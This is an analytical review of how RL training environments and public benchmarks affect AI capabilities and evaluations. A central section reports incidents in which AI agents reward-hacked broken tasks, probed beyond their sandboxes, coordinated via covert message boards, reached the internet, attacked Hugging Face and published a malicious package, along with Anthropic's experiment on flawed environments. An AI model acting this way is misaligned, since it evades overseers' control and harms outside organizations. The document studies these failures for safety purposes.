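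They also tried the CTF-Dojo approach, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful rollouts from a precursor to o3, and saw no improvement. Letting the model choose among several possible next actions helped only slightly. To estimate the effect of simply trying more often, they fitted this formula to the model's results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the estimated chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much repeated attempts fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. By the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues note that this many attempts might be feasible for someone using a private sandbox to search public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

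These modest gains are evidence against the strongest claims that environments speed up capability gains. OpenAI had better RL methods than most attackers and exercises of the same kind as the test, yet training on a few hundred of them did not make a capable general model much better at hacking. Gains in biology were larger, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of them to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The original model never refused the cyber tests, and browsing rarely helped with them.

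The paper attributes most of the failures to general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too soon. OpenAI had already used a great deal of RL to train gpt-oss on such skills, so the experiment measures only what 264 more exercises added. It doesn't show how much the earlier RL had contributed. Somebody who thinks environments drive progress could reasonably reply that the important training had already happened.

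This may explain why CTF-Dojo and OpenAI got such different results from training on successful rollouts. Qwen3 had more to learn about working through a long task at a command line, and training on other models' successes taught it some of that. gpt-oss had less to gain from this training. The two studies used different models and tests, so this explanation is only plausible, but it fits the early gains in tool use in Random-Crypto.

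Training on hacking exercises could also have a larger effect than OpenAI found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and left out some skills, including finding previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agent had simple tools, and specialized software might have helped it. Given the margin of error, they could also have missed a real gain of a few percentage points.

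METR (2025), an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. However, OpenAI implemented only two of METR's six proposals for additional tests, and it had limited the review to changes it could make in 14 business days. METR was also dissatisfied that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the "High" level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity.

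### From exercises to networks

A CTF exercise usually has one known weakness and a flag that proves success. An attacker on a company's network has to decide what to look for, move between machines and avoid causing disruptions that might attract attention. Researchers can train agents for this in simulated networks, but that reintroduces the reality gap between simulated and real networks.

Most of the 2026 work on such simulators trains specialized agents rather than language models. In *NASimJax* (2026), agents practised attacking randomly generated networks. Training on sparsely connected networks improved generalization, even to networks denser than any in training, but the test networks were also simulated.

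*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests network-defence agents outside the simulator they trained in. The agents work in a separate cyber range, where software translates real events into the simulator's terms and the agents' decisions into real commands. This is the right kind of test for the reality gap, but the researchers built only one network for it, and skill at defence may not carry over to attack.

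*The MAL Simulator* (2026) shows why such tests are scarce. Its agents train with uncertainty about the network's size and the attacker's strategy, to make them more likely to cope with a real network, but the paper evaluates them only in the simulator. Testing them on the emulated network that the simulator was based on would be "a major work in itself, without much precedent". *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) says that there is no agreed measure of how faithfully a simulated network reproduces a real one, and that building an accurate copy of every target is too expensive.

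Language-model agents can avoid part of this problem by practising on working software. Wu and Ho, at Stanford, used RL to train attackers and defenders in a network of containers, where a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 wrote real commands. They report that the attacker learned to carry out several useful steps in sequence. Commercial tools also support this kind of training. Dreadnode's *Worlds* generates artificial networks and possible routes through them. Its documentation describes the routes as both RL training data and evaluation benchmarks, so developers are responsible for keeping the ones they test on out of training.

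None of the language-model training studies measured whether practice made a model better at attacking systems that an organization uses and defends. OpenAI's ranges came closest, but Wallace and colleagues say that even these were simpler than a real company's network. The failures on those ranges are also an outdated guide to what the strongest models can do, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident is evidence of what those agents could do outside an exercise, but it doesn't show how much of the ability came from training on exercises like these.

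## What models learned from flaws in their own training sandboxes

Training in a sandbox can change what a model is able to do. It can also change the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, including how it reacts when the sandbox stands in the way of its task. How often a model breaks out depends on both:

P(escape) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose a model tries to escape its sandbox in one run in 1,000 and succeeds half the time, so it escapes in one run in 2,000. Enough skill to succeed every time would only double that rate. Training that led it to try in one run in ten would multiply the rate by 100 without teaching it anything new about breaking into computers.

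In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published investigations of incidents in which their models gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies looked for causes in their own training, and most of what they found concerns the first factor.

### Why a broken task can reward breaking the rules

Some training tasks can't be completed as intended because a file is missing or a tool doesn't work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe how models responded to such flaws. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its machine, took control of it and changed the time stamp directly. Another agent, which was supposed to recreate a software library, obtained the hidden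 original and handed in a copy. Both attempts earned a reward.

GRPO, which may not be the method OpenAI uses, reinforces a successful cheat most strongly when every honest attempt fails. In a group of 8, a single successful cheat then gets an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible. On a sound task where four honest attempts also succeed, the cheat's advantage is only about +0.77, and each honest success gets the same advantage.

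Broken tasks are also hard to filter out by pass rate. A developer can discard tasks that the model never solves, as DeepSeek did. But if the model cheats successfully on one attempt in fifty, a broken task has a pass rate of 2%, so it looks like the hard but learnable tasks that environment builders want.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In the February RL run for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments before continuing.

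### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training for several research models that it didn't plan to release. It had switched off internet access and communication between agents in many of the environments. But agents started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service meant for installing software, and some exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. In early July their activity overloaded the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which also wiped the notes, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

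The main evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software vulnerability to retrieve a flag. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. One of the research models trained that spring was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

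Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. A few agents read the board, recognized the activity as hacking and left.

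Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that couldn't be solved as specified.

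The two accounts describe the agents' aim somewhat differently. OpenAI says looking up solutions online was a primary motive. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, because within hours they had already found a way to produce the flags. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a flag obtained by the wrong route wouldn't count. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the route, so days of further hacking could not have improved their scores. The agents' behavior resembles what OpenAI elsewhere calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

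### What rose during training

After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to search records of earlier training, including the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting). In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents probed beyond the permitted limits of their environment at a rising rate. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI says that reinforcement of the probing "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the evaluation. In its technical report, it also says that reinforcement of the communication likely made a message board a more obvious idea.

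This account is plausible because the model practised both behaviours in training, earned rewards for at least some of them, and then did the same things on a larger scale in the evaluation. When the engineers wiped the first board, the agents built a second one by another route, so they weren't simply following notes that earlier agents had left.

But a rise in probing or serious communication during training doesn't show that reinforcement caused it. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. If RL also taught the model to work for longer, as it often does, probing could have increased for that reason alone. Serious communication could have increased because the model trained during the weeks when the first message board was filling up. Agents later in the run had more to find and more partners to exchange it with, regardless of how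 training had changed their weights.

Reinforcement also can't explain the first notes, since no model had yet been rewarded for leaving one. OpenAI believes they grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together through an approved tool. The models may have carried this collaboration over to a setting where it wasn't allowed.

METR's review can't settle this, because the earlier training incidents were outside its scope and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. With that access, they could test OpenAI's explanation.

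Another OpenAI result shows that propensity depends heavily on circumstances as well as training. OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (its standing instructions) that OpenAI uses in its products. The weights were the same in both conditions, and presumably so was most of the model's skill.

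### Anthropic's 80 flawed environments

Anthropic came closer to a controlled experiment. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own RL environments that models had exploited during training or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations of recent incidents. Another language model made up the response to every command in these simulations, so nothing the tested model did could reach a working system.

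The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons when a grader would score it for doing so. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

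A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September gives the numbers for one simulation. The simulation used a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack with easy technical steps, so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. The model could get the flag only by attacking a simulated Hugging Face, and notes from other agents explained how. The model trained on flawed environments carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, did not carry it out in any run.

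This is the best evidence that flaws in training environments can change how a model treats a sandbox. In the scenario, the model attacked targets unrelated to the 80 environments, so it hadn't just memorized particular loopholes. An earlier Anthropic study supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it in real programming environments. Learning to cheat there could lead to deception and sabotage elsewhere.

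The experiment would be stronger with a copy of Opus 4.8 trained for the same time on 80 sound environments. Without one, some of the change could come from additional RL of any kind, though that seems unlikely to account for much of it, since the production models had all been through extensive RL and scored zero. A bigger uncertainty is what proportion of flawed environments it takes to change a model's behaviour. Every environment in Anthropic's experiment was flawed, whereas a normal training run mixes a few flawed environments with many sound ones.

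By spring 2026, according to its records, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after they were fixed. That figure includes every kind of problem, so the share that had taught a model to cheat was probably lower. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

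### Evidence that training need not have this effect

In four cases, models that Anthropic was testing on capture-the-flag exercises broke into other organizations' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an error had left the test machines connected. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered the three cases then known. It described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models said they thought everything was simulated.

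By September, Anthropic had changed its position and concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that harm was more likely but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

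If RL had taught this habit, it should have become more common over training. Anthropic used an AI classifier to estimate how often milder versions of it occurred in training rollouts.

| Stage of RL | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

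The rate was flat or fell in every case. On a separate set of 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 early in RL to about 1.7 at the end, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic also found that adding more alignment environments, which train models to behave well, reduced biased reasoning in these scenarios.

These findings are evidence against the idea that RL in sandboxes inevitably makes models reckless. They are compatible with OpenAI's findings because the two companies measured different behaviours in different training environments. A model can probe its surroundings more often without rationalizing more.

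The training rates also poorly predict what a model will do later. Mythos 5 had one of the lowest rates in the table late in training but behaved worst in the incidents. Anthropic says it is unclear how the mild cases relate to the severe one, and it found no single root cause.

In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training rollouts, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These cases were concentrated in tasks where the model operated simulated websites and applications, and some of those tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation during training, but a model that carries that belief into a test connected to the real internet has learned something false about when its actions matter.

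METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Changed willingness and unmeasured skill

Anthropic's September results show that willingness and ability can move in opposite directions. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in a capture-the-flag scenario with no permitted solution, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary coding work.

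| Model | Severe harm, capture-the-flag | Tried to leave the sandbox, coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is far more capable than Sonnet 4.6, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding scenarios, while Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 in the capture-the-flag scenario. Propensity evidently varies between tasks rather than being a single quantity that training raises or lowers, so a reassuring result in one kind of task may not hold in another. The absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was right.

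In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, RL nearly eliminated the model's refusals but barely improved its hacking. Training in Anthropic's 80 environments greatly changed what Opus 4.8 was willing to do. The models and tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but in both cases a fairly small amount of RL clearly changed what the model was willing to do.

Flawed environments may still make models more skilled. An agent that takes control of its machine to finish a task has practised finding and using a weakness, and the reward makes it more likely to use the same method again. None of these investigations measured whether such practice made a model better at hacking. Anthropic deliberately removed most of the technical difficulty from its simulation, and OpenAI's charts show how often agents probed or communicated, which is weak evidence of how good they were at it.

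The clearest gain in ability during the Hugging Face incident came from the message board. METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, sometimes because one agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. The gain required no change to any model's weights during the evaluation, so it isn't evidence of learning from training. But it does mean a score for one isolated agent can understate what many copies of the same model can do when they can communicate.

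To separate a gain in skill from a gain in willingness, a developer would need to train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one in sound environments and one in flawed ones, and then instruct both to break into the same isolated practice systems. Given the same instruction, the copies would be almost equally willing to try, so any difference in their success rates would mostly reflect skill.

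## Whether building evaluations speeds up AI progress

Evaluators don't train models, but the test environments they build may make developers' work easier. This speeds up progress only if models would have taken longer to gain the tested abilities without those environments.

A public test can speed up a lab's progress by at most the time the lab would have taken to build an equally good test itself. If that would have taken three more months, the lab could then have done everything it did with the public test, only three months later. If the lab already had such a test, the public one sped up nothing. That time would probably be short for a coding test, which every lab wants, and longer for a test of some skill that no lab was working on.

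A public test could help developers by giving competing labs a common score to aim for and by saving them some engineering, since they can reuse its grader and software. They can also copy its tasks into their training data, or use its method to make thousands of similar ones. The best-documented case of reusing a test's method began with SWE-bench, a collection of bug-fixing tasks.

### From SWE-bench to its training sets

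Jimenez and colleagues wanted SWE-bench to help developers as well as measure their models. They released it in October 2023 with 19,000 training examples, which they described as "essential for advancing open model development". They fine-tuned two models on the examples, and each resolved 0.70% of the test tasks, compared with 1.96% for Claude 2. The examples contained bug reports and the programmers' fixes but no working containers, so a model could learn to imitate the fixes but couldn't attempt a task and get a score.

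Fourteen months later, a team that included no one from the SWE-bench team filled this gap with SWE-Gym. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* reports that the team used SWE-bench's scripts to extract tasks from other Python projects and to check that each programmer's fix made more tests pass. Setting up the right software for each task still took about 200 hours of work. The team ended up with 2,438 working tasks, slightly more than SWE-bench's 2,294. Fine-tuning on successful rollouts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task checked subset, from 7.0% to 20.6%.

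Four of the seven people who built SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang, Wettig and Press, were among the ten who released a training set, *SWE-smith*, in April 2025. SWE-bench rebuilds each project as it was when an old bug was reported, whereas *SWE-smith* sets up one working copy of each project and inserts bugs into it, mostly with a language model or a simple program. It keeps the bugs that break at least one test. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. Training on about 5,000 successful attempts at these tasks raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%.

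Other teams released tests and training sets together. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) came with 1,632 test tasks in seven programming languages and 4,723 more for RL. *R2E-Gym* (2025) is a training environment whose lead author had earlier built R2E, an evaluation set of 246 tasks. The *R2E-Gym* acknowledgements list a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds tests of dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) had reported that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 64.0% after training on tasks drawn from real projects.

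SWE-bench gave the builders of training sets a method, some of their software and a way to show that training had worked. It's less clear that any of this improved the best models. The rollouts used to train the *SWE-smith* model came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 58.2% in the same harness, 18 points higher than the model trained on them. Anthropic had reached that score before *SWE-smith* existed. The public training sets helped weaker open models catch up, which matters if the concern is who has access to an ability, but that is different from making the best models improve sooner.

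A developer can also use such tasks for RL, which doesn't require a stronger model to copy. *SWE-RM* (2025) says that grading by running tests made possible the recent training of Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1, all from Chinese developers, but it doesn't trace the models' training tasks back to SWE-bench. Programmers were running tests to check their fixes long before language models could write code, so a lab would hardly have needed a benchmark to think of grading this way.

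### What 500 tasks are worth to a lab

Labs' purchases suggest that they depend little on other people's tests. A start-up employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks, which would make benchmarks only 5–9% of requests. This is one person's impression, and it leaves out academic benchmarks, which labs get for free.

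Labs also build environments themselves, and one founder said they had recently been doing "substantially more" of it. Doing this in-house lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin, keep their training priorities secret and use their own expertise, especially in AI research. Labs therefore probably need the least outside help with environments for automated AI research, which is one of the abilities that safety evaluators most want to test.

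Replacing a benchmark also costs little. The table compares Barber and Denain's prices, from around the start of 2026, with the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending.

| Price per task | Cost of 500 tasks | Share of $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| $2,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| $20,000 (rare) | $10 million | 1% |

A public test may be worth even less to a lab that wants an advantage over its rivals, since those rivals can use it too. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive tasks as for non-exclusive ones.

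The price of a task can be a poor guide to its value. Interviewees said that a grader that resists reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Money doesn't remove that delay, which determines how much a public test speeds up AI progress. Good tasks also avoid wasted computing, which Mechanize estimates would cost $1.2 million for 500 bad tasks.

For 500 tasks to be worth a tenth of the $1 billion, each would have to be worth $200,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times the usual price. That seems implausible if the lab only trains on them. It is more plausible if the lab uses them to test which of two training methods works better, because the result can influence a far more expensive training run.

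A method for making tasks could also be worth more than the tasks in the original test. *SWE-smith*'s 50,137 tasks cost less than 3 cents each in computing, while buying that many at $200 each would cost about $10 million. The real saving is smaller because the cheaper tasks aren't as good. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* found that training on *SWE-smith* gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, even though *SWE-smith* is about 20 times as large.

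For coding, the case that public tests made little difference at the frontier seems stronger. Labs had the money and the commercial motive to build their own tests, and the basic idea was obvious. This argument is weaker for skills that labs had neglected, where a new test might draw their attention.

### Whether to publish tests of dangerous abilities

Safety researchers disagree about whether building capability benchmarks counts as safety work. Sceptics point out that a test of AI research skills helps people trying to automate AI research, because it shows where the model falls short. They find it harder to say who would use the score to make anything safer. An impressive result may attract investment, and a test that misses the real danger may give false reassurance.

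Defenders of benchmarks answer that labs already have their own internal tests, so a public one mostly informs everybody else. They also argue, as Open Philanthropy did in a call for proposals in early 2025, that governments and companies can't act on a capability threshold without a way to tell when a model has crossed it. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what a developer should do if a model reaches a certain level, but only if someone can measure that level reliably. A striking test result might also change the minds of politicians who think AI is a fad, but it might do the same for investors.

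The risk that an evaluation speeds up AI progress depends on its subject, because companies have more commercial reason to improve some abilities than others. A company has little to gain from selling a model that is good at designing biological weapons, so it would mostly use a test of that ability to find and reduce it. It has much more to gain from better programming and AI research. Hacking falls in between, since companies pay for help finding weaknesses in their own software. This reasoning doesn't apply to malicious users, who might learn from a published biology test or train an open-weight model on it.

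In its call, Open Philanthropy offered to fund harder tests of cyberattack and AI research skills, but also asked for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". Publishing only the best score that any model achieved on each task would be a partial safeguard. Governments would still learn what AI can do, but companies would find it harder to use the results to compete with one another.

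Some researchers who accept that sharing results speeds up progress don't think this is necessarily bad. In their view, developers will make the easy improvements to AI agents anyway, and it is better if they make them early, while models are weaker and people have time to respond. This argument depends on early progress using up improvements that would otherwise come later. If early progress also attracts more money and researchers, later progress could be faster too.

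BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, proposes that evaluators build tests of beneficial abilities, such as defending networks, speeding up vaccine development or helping with safety research, so that developers will train models to do well on them. It argues that designing a good evaluation is most of the work of building an RL environment. It suggests that evaluators start with a small batch of problems and try to sell a lab a set of about 100.

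If this would work for vaccines, a well-made hacking test could presumably steer developers towards hacking too. But BlueDot also warns evaluators that a good test isn't enough, and that they should make it easy to run, publicize it and offer to help companies use it. If so, a test that nobody promotes to labs would have little influence on training. BlueDot also recognizes that some supposedly safety-related tests would just reward general ability. It contrasts skill at Python, which is useful for almost anything, with skill at using a particular tool for studying the inner workings of models.

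### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Evaluators can keep their tasks private so that developers don't train on them. METR does this with most of the tasks it uses to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and they come with a request not to train on them.

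METR recalculated the models' time horizons without the public tasks to check whether those tasks were inflating its results. For most models, the time horizon changed by 5–10%, sometimes upwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of these tasks, which the previous version of Claude had never completed.

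Training on the public tasks could have produced this pattern, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on any of them. METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere, and a few tasks can greatly affect the estimate. But the scores alone couldn't rule out training on the public tasks, and they can't show whether Anthropic had built similar tasks of its own or whether anyone there got the idea from RE-Bench.

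Keeping a test's tasks private prevents labs from copying them, but labs can still aim for a higher score. METR publishes the time horizons, and a lab that wants a higher one can train on other long software tasks. Keeping tasks private therefore does more to protect the test's accuracy than to slow progress.

Keeping tasks private also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, could use only the public part of HCAST, METR's largest set of tasks, which was 11 of its 78 groups of related tasks. Outsiders can't look through the rest for broken graders or missing instructions, as they can with SWE-bench.

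METR offsets some of this by publishing its analysis code and raw data, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. This allowed someone who had written a task for HCAST to repeat the analysis using only the fully private tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* extends the trend to a date for the "Singularity", first given as mid-2039 and later corrected to mid-2030. The contributor remained unsure whether the result reflected reality or just the small number of tasks. They could check METR's calculations but not the quality of tasks that other people had written, and they caution that a task counts as private only as far as METR knows.

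Open Philanthropy asks the evaluators it funds to publish some tasks, keep a representative set private and measure the difference between models' scores on the two. Outsiders can then inspect the published tasks, and a large difference would suggest that a developer had trained on those tasks. The published tasks can still give developers a target and a method to copy.

### How to measure the effect

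METR's comparison can suggest whether models have learned particular public tasks, but not whether publishing those tasks made models better at the underlying skill. An experiment could provide better evidence about the effect of publishing. Evaluators might choose 20 harmless skills of similar difficulty and commercial value and build a private test for each. They would then pick 10 of the skills at random, publish a second test for each, including its tasks and grader, and track the best models' scores on all 20 private tests for a year.

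Suppose that over a year the private scores rose by 30 points for the skills with a published test and by 24 points for the others. The others would have gained 2 points a month, so the extra 6 points would amount to about three months of progress. Models couldn't get those points by memorizing the published tasks, because the scores come from the private tests. Choosing at random which skills get a published test would also avoid a problem with the historical record, where people tend to build benchmarks for skills that labs are already working on.

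The gap would understate the effect if practice on one skill also improved the others. It would overstate how much progress had sped up overall if labs moved staff from the unpublished skills to the published ones. With only 20 skills, the evaluators could easily miss a small effect.

Labs' records would help to explain any difference. If orders for training tasks in a skill rose soon after someone published a test of that skill, and orders for similar skills didn't, the test probably influenced what the lab trained on. Suppliers know when they received each order but often don't know what it was for. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the company's environments for RL versus producing model solutions, the founder said this "would be pretty hard to answer".

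## What follows for the design of evaluations

When developers train models in environments that resemble tests, a test score can mislead in either direction. A high score may reflect familiarity with similar tasks, while a low score from a model that hasn't practised on them may understate what it could do after a little training. Evaluators need a separate test for each problem. They can guard against familiarity by keeping the test tasks out of training, but they have to train a copy of the model on tasks of the same kind to find out how much practice would improve it.

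Familiarity with the tasks in a safety test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can make a newer model look safer by comparison. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a common method in which a developer treats a new model as acceptably safe if it scores consistently lower than an older model already judged safe. Suppose the older model scored 60%, including 15 points from tasks it remembered, and the new one scores 55% on tasks it has never seen. The comparison makes the new model look safer even though it is more capable.

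### Exact copies, near copies and shared generators

In the simplest kind of overlap, the exact test task or its solution was in the training data. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping tasks private. They can also put a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on one of those files. A model that can't complete it may still have seen the tasks, because people often copy a task without the string.

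A near copy is the same problem with different names or numbers, or a transcript of somebody solving it. Searching for identical text will miss many of these. Evaluators can avoid both exact and near copies by writing tasks from scratch after the developer has collected its training data.

Fresh tasks may also be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had memorized the old ones. An older model trained before either set existed can help separate the two explanations. Suppose it scores 50% on the old tasks and 45% on the fresh ones, while the new model scores 80% and 65%. The older model's 5-point drop suggests how much harder the fresh tasks are. The new model drops 15 points, and the extra 10 may be due to familiarity with the old tasks. This is only a rough estimate, because harder tasks may not lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by the same amount.

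Training and test tasks from the same generator overlap even when the test tasks are new and kept secret. For instance, the model that solved 88% of Random-Crypto's new easy puzzles barely improved on picoCTF. The 88% is a fair measure of whether the model can solve that kind of puzzle, but to measure broader skill, evaluators need tasks written by other people using another method.

Private tasks can also leak during the test. A developer's model usually runs on the developer's own computers, so the instructions, commands and results all pass through those computers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep or reuse this data, outside evaluators may reveal the whole test to the developer the first time they run it.

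### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified matters to safety evaluators as well as programmers, because OpenAI has used it to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found serious problems in 59.4% of them (about 82), such as tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had picked those 138 because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole set, but the audit does show that at least 16% of the 500 tasks were faulty.

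OpenAI also found that three leading models (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) had memorized some of the original fixes well enough to reproduce them, according to The Decoder. This shows that the models had seen those fixes, but not how much this raised their scores, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

Faulty tests lower scores and memorized solutions raise them, so the net error is unknown. Memorization helps especially on tasks with faulty tests. If a test accepts only the original programmer's version of a fix, a model that has memorized that version passes, while a model that writes a different correct fix fails.

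OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to Verdent, a company that sells coding tools, it has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones. OpenAI says frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the flawed tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

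If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 10 points from broken tasks, so models can evidently pass some of them. A model may guess the missing detail, remember it or look it up, and readers can't tell which from the score.

The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts, the model had looked up the fix in the project's saved history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

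If the audited attempts were typical, the model looked up the fix for about 55 of the 87 points, yet sealing the sandbox lowered the score by only 14. The model could evidently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, so the 63% figure overstates how much of the score depended on doing so. Some of the 14 points may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. Sealing the sandbox doesn't stop the model from using fixes it remembers from training, so the 73.0% may still be too high.

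### One model with two scores

Changing the harness can show whether a score depends on it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported two scores for the model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

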